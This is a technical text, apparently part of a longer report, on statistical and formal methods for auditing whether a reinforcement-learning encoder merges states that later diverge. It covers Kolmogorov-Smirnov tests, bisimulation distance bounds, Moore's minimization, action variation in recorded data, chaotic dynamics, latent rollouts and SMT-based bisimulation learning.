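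### A test on 50 returns per state

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares whole distributions of returns. Let F₁(x) be the share of runs from the first state with a return of at most x, and F₂(x) the same for the second state. The test uses the largest gap between them,

D = maxₓ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|.

With n independent runs from each state, a gap above about 1.36 × √(2/n) is significant at the 5% level. For 50 runs per state, the threshold is about 0.27.

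Suppose 12 of the 50 runs from the first state and 28 of the 50 from the second have a return of 5 or less, and the gap is largest at that return. Then D = 16/50 = 0.32, which is above the threshold. Two states with the same distribution of returns would produce a gap at least this large only about 1.2% of the time.

Every run should use the same sequence of actions, because choosing new random actions for each run would hide faults like the squaring encoder's.

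The auditor should also run two batches of 50 runs from the same state and compare them. The gap between the batches should exceed 0.27 in about 5% of repeats. If it exceeds 0.27 much more often, the runs probably aren't independent, or the simulator isn't restoring the state properly. If the gap is exactly 0 every time, the simulator may be reloading its random seed along with the state, which would make all the runs identical.

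The test is weak at detecting rare disasters. If one state leads to a crash in 10% of runs and the other never does, the true gap may be only 0.1, and it takes about 370 runs per state to lower the threshold to that level. An auditor who cares about crashes should count them separately. D also doesn't measure the size of the difference in return, since a return of −100 in one run in ten produces the same gap as a return of −1 with the same frequency.

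### Correcting for many pairs

An auditor who tests 1,000 harmless pairs at the 5% level will get about 50 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests, this raises the threshold from 0.27 to about 0.46, so the gap of 0.32 is no longer significant. Each action sequence is a separate test, so 1,000 pairs with ten sequences each make 10,000 tests.

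Testing in two stages takes fewer runs. The auditor screens all 1,000 pairs with 50 runs per state, then retests the 50 or so whose differences exceed the ordinary threshold, using 200 fresh runs per state. The correction in the second stage covers only 50 tests, so the threshold is about 0.20. The two stages take about 120,000 runs, compared with about 560,000 to reach the same threshold for every pair in one stage. However, the first stage will miss some real but modest differences.

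The second stage must not reuse the runs that made a pair look suspicious, because the pair stood out in those runs partly by luck. The same applies to recorded outcomes that the auditor used to rank pairs during the search.

### The largest gaps over all merged pairs

Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs*, summarise a whole encoder with two numbers:

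ε_R = max |R(x₁, a) − R(x₂, a)| and

ε_T = max Σ_c |P(c | x₁, a) − P(c | x₂, a)|.

Both maxima run over every action a and every pair of observations x₁ and x₂ with the same code. P(c | x, a) is the probability that the next code is c. The reward gap ε_R measures the difference in reward over one step, and the transition gap ε_T measures the difference in next-code probabilities over one step. ε_T is at most 2, which it reaches when two observations with the same code never lead to the same next code under the same action.

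For the squaring encoder, ε_R is 0 and ε_T is 2, because states 1 and −1 earn the same immediate reward but move to different codes. For an encoder that drops Pendharkar's random bit and keeps the background, ε_R is 1 and ε_T is 0, because the bit affects the reward but not the next code. An encoder that maps every state to the same code also has an ε_T of 0, and any harm it does appears in ε_R.

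Suppose someone builds a model on the codes and computes its optimal action values (the expected return from taking an action and then acting as well as possible). Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues bound the largest error in these values by

ε_R + γ ε_T R_max / (2(1 − γ)),

where R_max is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor, by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward.

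The printed bound seems to lack a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Suppose two merged states each loop back to themselves forever, with a reward of 0 per step in one and 0.1 in the other. With γ = 0.9, their true values are 0 and 1. A model that averages their rewards predicts a reward of 0.05 per step and a value of 0.5, so its predicted value is wrong by 0.5 in both states. But ε_R is 0.1 and ε_T is 0, so the printed bound allows an error of only 0.1.

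Two lemmas in Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supply the missing factor. The corrected bound is

[ε_R + γ ε_T R_max / (2(1 − γ))] / (1 − γ),

which gives 1 in this example. Jiang and colleagues measure each state's gap from the average of its group, but the largest gap between two members is at least as big, so the bound also holds for pairs.

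Small gaps can produce a large bound. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1, ε_R = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.02, the error in action values could be as large as 1. The bound on the loss from following the model's best policy is 2/(1 − γ) times as large, or 20. This bound is uninformative because no policy can earn more than 10 in total.

### When splitting a pair makes things worse

A real difference between two merged states isn't always a reason to separate them. Merged states share data, and an agent with little data may learn more from one rough group than from two exact ones. Jiang and colleagues describe this trade-off by adding an estimation error to the bracket in the bound:

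R_max / (1 − γ) × √( log(2NA/δ) / (2n) ).

N is the number of codes, A is the number of actions, n is the smallest number of samples for any code and action, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

With 100 codes, 4 actions, 50 samples for each code and action, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, this term is about 3.1. Splitting every code in two leaves 25 samples for each and raises the term to about 4.6. The split therefore improves the bound only if it lowers the rest of the bracket by more than about 1.4.

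Their algorithm uses a statistical test to choose between a coarse grouping and a finer one, and they prove the first guarantee for this family of tests that holds with limited data. But this trade-off applies to learning a policy from a fixed dataset. An auditor checking whether an encoder has lost a safety-relevant difference should still report any such loss.

### A pair bounds the maximum from below

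Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues write that ε_R and ε_T can be computed empirically over the training environments. This is true if the environment is small enough to list completely. A search covers only some of the merged pairs, so it can establish a lower bound on ε_R, such as 0.4, but not an upper bound. The Jensen-Shannon bound for phone screens is also a lower bound.

In a deterministic simulator, one matched step from each state gives that pair's exact gaps. Otherwise the auditor must allow for sampling error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are 50 runs per state, the observed gap in average reward is within about 0.27 of the true one with 95% confidence. If the observed gap is 0.40, then ε_R is at least 0.13 at the same confidence level.

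If that pair was the worst of 1,000, the margin grows to 0.46 and we can conclude nothing from the same observation. The correction is needed because the largest of many noisy gaps is nearly always larger than the true gap for that pair. If the reward were a fair coin toss in every state, all the true gaps would be 0, but the largest observed gap among 1,000 pairs would typically still be about a third.

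Estimates of ε_T have a worse bias. If both states lead to the same 100 codes with equal probability, 50 runs from each state will produce many codes that appear in only one sample. The differences in code frequency will then sum to about 1.3, although the true value is 0. A better method is to choose a group of codes C before the runs and compare how often each state leads there. Twice the difference between the true probabilities of reaching C is a lower bound on ε_T.

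When codes are vectors of real numbers, ε_T is too strict. If two merged states lead to next codes only 0.001 apart, the codes still count as completely different and ε_T is 2. A graded measure has to account for how different the next states are.

### Bisimulation distance

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, use a bisimulation distance that comes from work by Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup. It is the function d that satisfies

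d(s, t) = maxₐ [ (1 − γ)|R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ].

W_d is the *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions over next states. It is the smallest total needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability p from state u to state v adds p × d(u, v) to the total. In a deterministic environment, each distribution puts all its probability on one state, so W_d is the distance d between the two next states.

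The distance d appears on both sides of its own definition, but starting from d = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly always leads to the same answer. The distance is 0 exactly when the states are bisimilar, and optimal values can differ by at most d(s, t)/(1 − γ). For the two states that lead back to themselves, d = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9d, so d = 0.1. Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives a value gap of at most 1, which is the true gap.

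Some papers, including the one by Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues, leave out the factor 1 − γ in front of the reward term. Their distances are larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so before combining a distance from one paper with a bound from another, an auditor should check that both use the same scaling.

In a deterministic environment, applying the definition step by step connects it directly to matched rollouts. Let rₜ and r′ₜ be the rewards at step t from the two states. Then d(s, t)/(1 − γ) is the largest value that

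Σₜ γᵗ |rₜ − r′ₜ|

can take for any shared sequence of actions. Any matched rollout therefore gives a lower bound on the distance, even if it stops early.

To test the squaring encoder, we apply the actions +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on to states 1 and −1, which it merges. From −1, the system reaches state 0 every other step and collects a reward, while from 1 it moves between 2 and 1 and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps give a sum of about 3.09, so the distance is at least 0.309. The full distance is 0.474, which allows a value gap of 4.74. The two states have the same optimal value, but the distance is large because it compares them under the same actions.

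### An upper bound from the largest losses

Computing the distance exactly is impractical in a large environment. Gelada and colleagues bound it using the errors of a world model that predicts rewards and next codes. L_R is the largest error in predicted reward over all states and actions. L_P is the largest Wasserstein distance between the predicted distribution of the next code and the true distribution. The bound also depends on two *Lipschitz constants* of the world model. K_R is the most that the predicted reward can change per unit of distance between codes, and K_P is the same for the predicted next code.

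Their Theorem 3 then gives

d(s₁, s₂) ≤ (1 − γ)K_R / (1 − γK_P) × ‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ + 2[ L_R + γ L_P K_R / (1 − γK_P) ].

For a merged pair the distance between codes is 0, so only the second term remains. With γ = 0.9, both Lipschitz constants equal to 1 and both losses equal to 0.01, it is

2 × [0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.1] = 0.2.

Dividing by 1 − γ gives a value gap of up to 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is a fifth of the largest possible value.

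The proof treats each code as a state of the world model and measures how far a real state can be from its own code. Call the largest such distance e. One step of prediction contributes at most (1 − γ)L_R from the reward and γ(1 − γ)L_P K_R/(1 − γK_P) from the next code, and the later steps contribute at most γe. Solving for e gives the expression in square brackets. Two merged states share a code, so they can be at most 2e apart. (The last line of the printed proof has a loss where K_R should be, but the earlier steps confirm the theorem's constants.)

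If both losses are 0, merged states must be bisimilar, which agrees with the result of Yu and colleagues for perfect predictors. The reward loss is essential because L_P would be 0 for the encoder that dropped an unstable variable, so the fault could show up only in L_R.

A small latent prediction error means little by itself. Shrinking every code to a tenth of its size divides L_P by ten but multiplies K_R by ten, so the bound stays the same.

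However, it is very sensitive to K_P and γ. In the table, K_R is fixed at 1 and both losses at 0.01, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| γ | K_P | Bound on distance | Bound on value gap | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 18 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2 | 200 | 100 |

In the last two rows the bound is larger than any value the system could have, so it is useless. The theorem applies only if K_P is below 1/γ. Gelada and colleagues call this assumption relatively strong, because it excludes models in which nearby codes move apart quickly.

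### From largest losses to average losses

L_R and L_P are maxima over every state and action, so nobody can measure them in a large environment. Training and testing give average losses over the states that a policy visits. Gelada and colleagues proved a bound on values from average losses and speculated that they could also bound bisimulation distance. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) proves such a bound for world models with a finite set of codes.

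Let ℓ_R and ℓ_P be the average losses under policy π, and let ξ(s) be the share of time that the policy spends in state s in the long run. For two states with the same code,

d_π(s₁, s₂) ≤ [ ℓ_R + γ ℓ_P K_R / (1 − γK_P) ] × [ 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂) ].

The first bracket has the same form as before. The second replaces the factor of 2 and is needed because the average can be small even when the error in a rare state is large. If a state occurs 1% of the time, an error of 1 there adds only 0.01 to the average, so an auditor who knows only that the average is 0.01 can't rule out an error of 1 in that state.

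With the same numbers as before, the first bracket is 0.1. If each state takes up half of the time, the bound is 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4. If each takes up 1%, the bound is 20. The distance can never exceed 1 when rewards span a range of 1, so for two equally common states the bound is informative only if each takes up more than a fifth of the time, which is possible for at most four states.

In a continuous environment, the policy usually has zero probability of visiting any exact state, so the bound for an individual pair is infinite. However, if the average distance between a state and its code is at most 0.1, then at most 20% of visits can be to states where that distance is 0.5 or more. The diverging pairs that an audit is meant to find may still all be in that 20%.

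The distance d_π is also on-policy, so under a random policy it is 0 between states 1 and −1, which the squaring encoder merges. The bound provides no guarantee for a planner that considers other actions, however small the losses are.

### How many steps the estimate needs

Delgrange and colleagues estimate ℓ_R by averaging the error in predicted reward over T steps. For the transition loss, they average

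1 − P̄(next code | current code, action),

where P̄ is the probability that the world model gave to the code that actually came next. They state that both estimates are within ε of their targets with probability at least 1 − δ if

T ≥ log(4/δ) / (2ε²).

Their experiments use ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which requires about 33,400 steps. Estimating the resulting bound on values to within 0.01 takes far more steps, because the bound multiplies errors in the losses. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −½ and ½, it can take about 100 million steps by their formula.

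The guarantee relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which in its standard form assumes independent samples. Consecutive steps of a trajectory aren't independent, and Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own sample-size result. An auditor can reduce the dependence by taking one step from each of many episodes, or steps that are far apart.

The transition estimate also has a more basic limitation. It targets an upper bound on ℓ_P rather than ℓ_P itself, so even a perfect model of a random environment gets a poor score. Suppose an action leads to code A or code B with equal probability, and the world model predicts exactly that. Its true transition loss is 0, but the estimate is 0.5 because the model gave a probability of one half to whichever code came next.

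A deterministic environment has the same problem, because merging states can make it look random. If a cart takes several steps to cross a region where every state has the same code, the code alone isn't enough to predict when it will change.

### Guarantees and results in five control tasks

Delgrange and colleagues tested their method on five standard simulated control tasks (CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot, Pendulum and LunarLander). They trained an ordinary policy, then used its behavior to train an encoder with codes of 9 to 16 bits, a world model, and a simpler policy that takes only the code as input. The simpler policies eventually got about as much reward as the originals. The reward loss stayed low, but in most cases the estimated transition loss ended between 0.2 and 0.6.

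The bound guaranteed by these losses is probably too loose to be useful. The paper also defines a distance based on labels, such as whether a failure has occurred, and bounds its average by γℓ_P/(1 − γ). This distance can't exceed 1, but with γ = 0.9, even a transition loss of 0.2 gives a bound of 1.8. The loss would have to be below about 0.11 for the bound to fall below 1. Since the policies performed well, the true error was probably much smaller than the bound, and part of the gap must come from the way the estimate penalises randomness.

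In the same paper, the researchers also use a stronger protection that doesn't depend on statistics. They write the labels directly into some of the code's bits, so the encoder can never merge two states with different labels. This works only for differences that someone has thought to label, but for those it is more reliable than any bound on average loss.

Without further safeguards, the encoder collapsed to a single code after a few training steps. On CartPole, sampling the training data uniformly left only two codes in use, and sampling rarely used codes more often gave better results.

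*Deep SPI* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to a policy that is still learning. Losses measured under the old policy may not apply to the new one, because changing the policy changes the states it visits. The paper shows that keeping each new policy close enough to the previous one preserves a guarantee of improvement, and it relates the reward and transition losses to the quality of the representation during these updates. Its algorithm trains on both losses while limiting how far the policy moves. On Atari games, it matched or exceeded DeepMDP and PPO, a standard learning method. This makes average losses more useful for training, but the guarantee still covers only policies near the current one, and a planner may evaluate very different actions.

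### Using a pair to check an upper bound

Merged pairs can show that an estimate of the losses used in an upper bound is too low. A world model has to predict the same reward for two states with the same code. If their real rewards under some action are 0 and 1, any prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. In general, if the rewards of a merged pair differ by g, L_R is at least g/2. By the same argument, if the true distributions of their next codes are a Wasserstein distance w apart, L_P is at least w/2.

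Suppose a developer reports that neither loss exceeded 0.01 on any test transition, and concludes from Theorem 3 that merged states are at most 0.2 apart. In a deterministic simulator, an auditor then finds a merged pair whose discounted reward gaps add up to 3 in a matched rollout. With γ = 0.9, that pair is at least 0.3 apart. If the Lipschitz constants are right, one of the losses must exceed 0.01 at some state and action not in the test data.

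The rollout also narrows down the source of the error. If the rewards differ at the first step, the world model's reward prediction is wrong for at least one member of the pair. If the rewards agree but the next codes differ, the transition prediction is wrong. If both agree, the successors form another merged pair, and the auditor can repeat the comparison one step later.

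## What sampled trajectories cannot show

One confirmed diverging pair proves that an encoder has lost information that affects the future, however many other pairs are harmless. A search that finds no diverging pair proves much less, because the auditor may not have tested the states or actions that would reveal one.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose an auditor draws n merged pairs at random, runs each under a random shared sequence of actions, and finds no divergence. If a fraction p of such draws diverge, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. The limit is 0.3% for 1,000 pairs and 0.03% for 10,000 pairs, which still allows up to 300 diverging draws per million.

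The calculation assumes independent draws. If the 1,000 pairs come from only 20 episodes, and pairs from one episode tend to behave alike, the sample may provide little more information than 20 independent draws. The limit would then be about 14%.

The limit also holds only for the distribution that the auditor sampled. If every kind of pair is at most ten times as common in deployment as in the audit, the limit is at most ten times as high. The audit gives no limit for kinds of pairs that it could never have drawn. The adversary playing against Balogh and Jelasity's chess models exposed errors that ordinary games had rarely revealed.

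A planner can have a similar effect to that adversary. It looks for action sequences that score well in the world model, and some sequences score well only because the model is wrong about them. The test sequences should therefore include the planner's candidates as well as random ones. The auditor can also search for bad cases, but pairs found that way aren't random draws and can't count towards n.

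### Differences that only one long sequence reveals

Under the 3/n limit, a pair counts as harmless if the sequence drawn for it produces no difference, so a pair that diverges under one sequence in a million will nearly always pass.

For a deterministic environment with n states, Edward Moore proved in 1956 that if any sequence of actions separates two states, some sequence of at most n − 1 actions does. The proof groups together states that no sequence of up to h actions can separate. *Minimization of Automata* (2010) gives the rule for going one step further:

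p ≡ₕ₊₁ q if and only if p ≡ₕ q, and p·a ≡ₕ q·a for every action a.

Here p ≡ₕ q means that p and q are in the same group after h steps, and p·a is the state that follows p under action a. If a step splits no group, the next step applies the same rule to the same groups, so no group splits again. Each step before that adds at least one group. Unless all the states are equivalent, there are at least two groups after the first step, and there are never more than n, so the splitting ends by step n − 1.

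The theorem guarantees that a short enough separating sequence exists, but random actions may not produce it. With 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of length 10. If only one of them separates the states, a million random rollouts have about a 38.5% chance of missing it, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3.1 million rollouts. If the only separating sequence has length 20, there are more than a trillion possibilities, and a million rollouts will almost certainly miss it.

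Trying every sequence isn't practical in general either. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) first derives a looser limit of n² on the length and calls checking all sequences up to that length "a terrible algorithm". With seven states and two actions, the limit is 49, and there are about 560 trillion sequences of that length.

### Searching for the separating actions

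If the auditor has a complete table of the environment's transitions, splitting groups is much faster than trying sequences. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a machine that reads binary digits and detects 010 or 110. Its seven states are Reset and the partial inputs 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the machine returns to Reset after every three digits, the groups split as follows:

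| Groups that split | Digits that separate them |
|---|---|
| {01, 11} from all the others | 0 |
| {0, 1} from {00, 10, Reset} | 1, 0 |
| {Reset} from {00, 10} | 0, 1, 0 |

The seven states reduce to four groups. The method also produces the separating sequences. If an action takes two states to groups that are already separate, the auditor puts that action before the sequence that separates those groups. Telling Reset from 00 takes three digits, one fewer than the number of groups, so Moore's limit can't be lowered for the reduced machine.

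*On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) gives a worst-case running time proportional to the square of the number of states. The running time is often far less. Each round takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions, so with a million states, four actions and ten rounds, the algorithm takes about 40 million basic steps. That single run determines which pairs of states are equivalent.

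Nobody has such a table for a robot simulator, but an auditor can search outwards from one merged pair. The auditor applies each action to both states, saves the two results, and continues from every saved pair. With 4 actions, searching to a depth of 10 takes at most about 1.4 million matched steps and can't miss a separating sequence of that length. If only one such sequence exists, random rollouts need about 31 million matched steps to find it with 95% probability.

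The search can skip pairs it has already visited, but it has to identify them by their full simulator states. If it identifies them by their codes, the encoder's own merges will hide parts of the environment. Păsăreanu, Pelánek and Visser show this with a small program in *Predicate Abstraction with Under-Approximation Refinement*. Their search runs the real program but stores only the current code location and whether the variable x is below 2. It therefore treats location D with x = 0 as the same as location D with x = 1, and never reaches location E with x = 1. Their method then uses a theorem prover to check whether all the states that share a stored summary can make the same moves. If not, it adds another condition, here x < 1, and the search reaches the missing state.

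For long sequences or continuous actions, the auditor has to optimise instead. One way is to sample a few hundred action sequences, keep those that drive the two real states furthest apart, and sample again around them, much as LeWM's planner does when it searches for a route to a goal. This works if the gap between the states grows gradually. If the gap stays at zero until the last digit of a combination lock is entered, the search is no better than guessing. The auditor can then use a simulator variable that changes earlier, such as the number of correct digits entered, as an intermediate target.

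### Actions that the data never vary

An auditor working only from recorded episodes can't choose the actions, and sees only the one action the policy took in each recorded state. *Two Actions from One State* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for environments that respond roughly linearly to actions, and proves that more recordings don't help if the policy never varies its action in a given state.

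Suppose the next position y depends on the current position s and the action a, and the policy always chooses a = −2s. The environment might follow y = 3s + a or y = 5s + 2a. Under this policy both rules give y = s, so they produce identical recordings however long the policy runs. But if the agent takes action a = 0 at s = 1, the first rule moves it to 3 and the second to 5. Any estimate of this next position computed from the recordings is the same in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 1 in one of them.

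Most policies vary their actions a little. Let ζₜ be the part of the action at step t that the state doesn't determine. The information in the recordings about the effect of a change in direction w is then proportional to

Σₜ (w · ζₜ)².

If the policy varies its action a tenth as much, learning the effect equally well takes a hundred times as many recordings. If the policy never varies the action in direction w, the sum is zero for any number of recordings.

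The same gap can hide a bad merge. Two states that differ only in whether a car's brakes work will look alike in every recording where the driver doesn't brake.

Wu and colleagues tested extra data in a square divided into four hidden zones, where the same push moves the agent differently in each zone. With 2 million recorded steps, LeWM reached goals in another zone in 35% of trials. Another 1.2 million steps raised this only to 38%. They also tried adding forks, each of which ran two actions from the same restored state. Adding 1,024 forks to the original 2 million steps raised success to 48%.

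Missing action variation was only one of the problems. Training the model to recover the previous code from the next code and the action, which requires no forks, raised the success rate to 61%. But it also made the model much worse at predicting what each push does, with the median error rising from 0.14 to 0.89. Adding the forks raised the success rate to 68% and reduced the error to 0.09. A higher success rate therefore doesn't show that a model has learned how the environment responds to actions.

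Forks also help only in the action dimensions they vary. In TwoRoom, Wu and colleagues treat five consecutive two-dimensional moves as one ten-dimensional action. When their forks varied only four of these dimensions, the model's predictions explained 64% of the variation in action effects within those four and 10% in the other six. When the forks varied all ten, the predictions explained 68% in both groups. An audit should therefore vary every part of the action, since moving only a robot's shoulder reveals little about a fault that affects its wrist.

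### Systems in which small differences grow

In a chaotic system, nearly any two states diverge eventually. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the standard formula for two trajectories that start a tiny distance δ₀ apart. After time t, the distance between them is about

e^(λt) δ₀.

The growth rate λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, and 1/λ is the *Lyapunov time*. The paper describes the Lyapunov time as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless, but the distance grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each Lyapunov time, so the useful horizon also depends on how precisely the starting state is known. If λ is 1 per second, a difference of one millionth grows to 1 in about 14 seconds. Making the initial difference a hundred times smaller delays this by less than 5 seconds.

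*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured these exponents for simulated robots under trained policies. In three simple tasks, two common learning methods produced policies with negative exponents, so small disturbances died out. In four walking and running tasks, the exponent was positive for every method tested. Those policies could react to the disturbance, but a matched rollout applies a fixed sequence of actions. An auditor therefore has to measure the exponent again under fixed actions.

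In such a system, an encoder with limited precision will always merge some states that later diverge. These count as diverging pairs, but they don't reveal a fault that a better encoder could fix. To tell the difference, the auditor can add a third rollout from a copy of the first state, changed by about the size of the sensor noise. If the copy ends up as far from the original as the second state does, sensor noise is enough to explain the gap.

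The encoder that dropped the variable u merged two states whose gap grew from 0.01 to 10.24 in ten steps. If a sensor can measure u to within 0.0001, a difference of that size grows to only about 0.1 in the same time. The gap between the merged states is a hundred times larger, so the encoder dropped a difference it could have recorded.

The auditor has to compare the two gaps early in the rollout, because two walking robots can only get so far out of step. Once both gaps have reached that maximum, they look the same, but the auditor can still start many runs from each state with small disturbances and compare how often the robot falls.

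### Systems that cannot return to a chosen state

All these tests assume that the auditor can restore a state. Even in a simulator, a restored state may not match the original exactly. Wu and colleagues checked 200 restored states on Reacher. The joint positions and velocities matched almost to machine precision, but the images only just passed, with an error of 0.0199 against a limit of 0.02.

They also deliberately made the restoration worse by moving the start of one branch in the world with four zones. At the largest shift, the distance between the two starts was typically 8.7 times the size of an action's effect. Models trained on these forks still succeeded in 61% of trials, compared with 68% for exact restoration, but the error in the predicted action effects, measured in the worst zone, rose from 0.22 to 6.66. Planning can tolerate a poor reset, but this error matters more for an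 audit because an audit measures the effects themselves.

Pairing recorded transitions that had similar starts, instead of restoring states, gave a success rate of 59 to 66%. The worst-zone error ranged from 0.17 to 0.87, with no clear trend as the distance between starts increased. Nearby recordings may therefore be a usable substitute when the policy happens to have taken different actions from similar states.

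Wu and colleagues haven't tested their method on physical robots. On a robot, an auditor could set up each of the two starting conditions many times, apply the same commands, and compare the two sets of outcomes. Reset errors widen the spread within each set, so the comparison needs more runs and can miss small differences. Alternating between the two conditions keeps battery drain or joint wear from being mistaken for a difference between them. In a chaotic system, even a good reset is useful only for short rollouts, because the reset error grows as fast as any other difference.

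### Rollouts inside a recurrent world model

Even when real rollouts are hard to collect, running both states inside the world model instead is pointless if their codes match exactly, and it can be misleading if the codes are only close.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied two versions of Dreamer's recurrent world model on four simulated control tasks. They ran each model 50 steps ahead, decoded the body's position from the codes, and compared it with the position in the simulator under the same actions. They also trained five extra networks to predict the next code. Disagreement among such networks is a common warning sign that a model's inputs are unlike its training data.

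The disagreement was a useful warning only at the start of rollouts from unfamiliar states. It was high at first but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, while the position error kept accumulating. In rollouts from familiar states, the disagreement stayed low even as the error grew. The decoder is unlikely to be the main cause of the error, because it remained accurate when the model started in a familiar state and received a new observation at every step.

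According to Berger and colleagues, this happens because latent rollouts drift towards regions that the training data cover well, where the five networks agree. Two-dimensional plots of the codes show such a drift, although the researchers describe this evidence as qualitative. In a similar running task, a model that predicted the physical state directly didn't return to familiar regions. Its predictions became unstable, which at least makes the failure visible.

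The models also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. Berger and colleagues suggest that this is because the familiar regions are mostly ones where the robot performs well. The training method may also contribute, since Dreamer's policy learns from predicted rewards and can learn to prefer actions whose rewards the model overestimates.

The study did not test merged pairs, but it has a fairly direct consequence for an audit. Two latent rollouts can drift into the same familiar region while the real futures separate. Low disagreement would not reveal this error, so the audit has to use outcomes from the environment.

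### Checking every state with a solver

For some systems, it is possible to check a merge for every state without running any of them. Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer (2024), in *Bisimulation Learning*, do this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a formula containing logic and arithmetic. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Fit a small decision tree that sorts a sample of states into classes.
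2. Ask the solver for any state in the whole system that breaks the conditions for a bisimulation.
3. If the solver finds one, add it to the sample and fit the tree again, with an extra layer if necessary.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, stop. The classes are correct even for states that were never in the sample.

One of their examples is a program that takes two whole numbers and keeps subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. It has infinitely many states but needs only three classes. In the first, the numbers are equal. In the second, they are unequal and both positive, so the program will finish. In the third, they are unequal and at least one is zero or negative, so it will run forever.

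These classes ignore how many steps the program takes to finish. To prove that the program finishes, the method learns a *ranking function*, which assigns each state a non-negative whole number that must fall at every step within the class. For two positive numbers, their sum is such a function. Ignoring the number of steps keeps the classes few, but it would treat a crash after one step the same as a crash after a hundred. A stricter version counts every step but usually needs many more classes.

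The largest finite systems tested were clock synchronisation protocols with 250 million states. The method took 0.6 to 1.6 seconds on average for these. On one of them, the established model checker nuXmv needed 193 seconds to verify one property and reached the 500-second limit on another. The method's running time depends more on how complicated the classes are than on the number of states. The method also handled 12 programs with unbounded whole numbers, 11 of them in under a second on average.

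*Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to systems that can move to several next states. The solver now looks for two states in the same class where one can make a move that the other cannot match. This is close to a search for diverging pairs, except that a move can count as a match even if it corresponds to a different action.

An audit has to compare the same action on both sides. For a fixed encoder φ and a deterministic environment, where T(s, a) is the next state, the question for the solver would be whether any states s and t and any action a satisfy

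φ(s) = φ(t), and either R(s, a) ≠ R(t, a) or φ(T(s, a)) ≠ φ(T(t, a)).

A solver can search for two states with the same code and an action after which their rewards or next codes differ. For the squaring encoder, states 1 and −1 with the action +1 are a solution. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the codes define a bisimulation and no merged pair can ever differ in reward. If it finds a pair whose next codes differ, the auditor still has to run the two states forward, because the codes may differ even if the rewards never do.

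Several things prevent this from working on a large neural encoder. The solver needs formulas for both the environment and the encoder. The systems in the two papers use whole numbers, and the trees apply a few linear tests to them. The researchers also left programs that use data structures or call outside libraries out of the 2025 tests on ordinary software. A robot simulator has continuous states, collisions and a renderer, and even a small world model like LeWM has millions of parameters. Non-linear formulas take a lot of computation to check, and for some kinds no algorithm can always give an answer. Abate and colleagues leave continuous states and neural classifiers to future work.

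A tolerance also doesn't divide the states into classes, because s can be within the tolerance of t, and t within the tolerance of u, while s and u are too far apart to count as merged. Both papers cover only which next states are possible, not how probable they are.

Some systems have no finite set of classes to find. Abate and colleagues give the example of a counter that goes down by one until it reaches zero, where an observer sees only whether the number is even, odd or zero. Every starting number produces a different sequence of observations, so each needs its own class, and the method never stops enlarging its tree.

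A solver may still be useful for the parts of a task that have simple rules. For example, the file operations on a phone could be written as a small program with a few variables that record which files exist and where they are. A solver could then prove which of the program's states an encoder has to keep apart. Sampling would still be needed to test whether a neural encoder does so on real screenshots.
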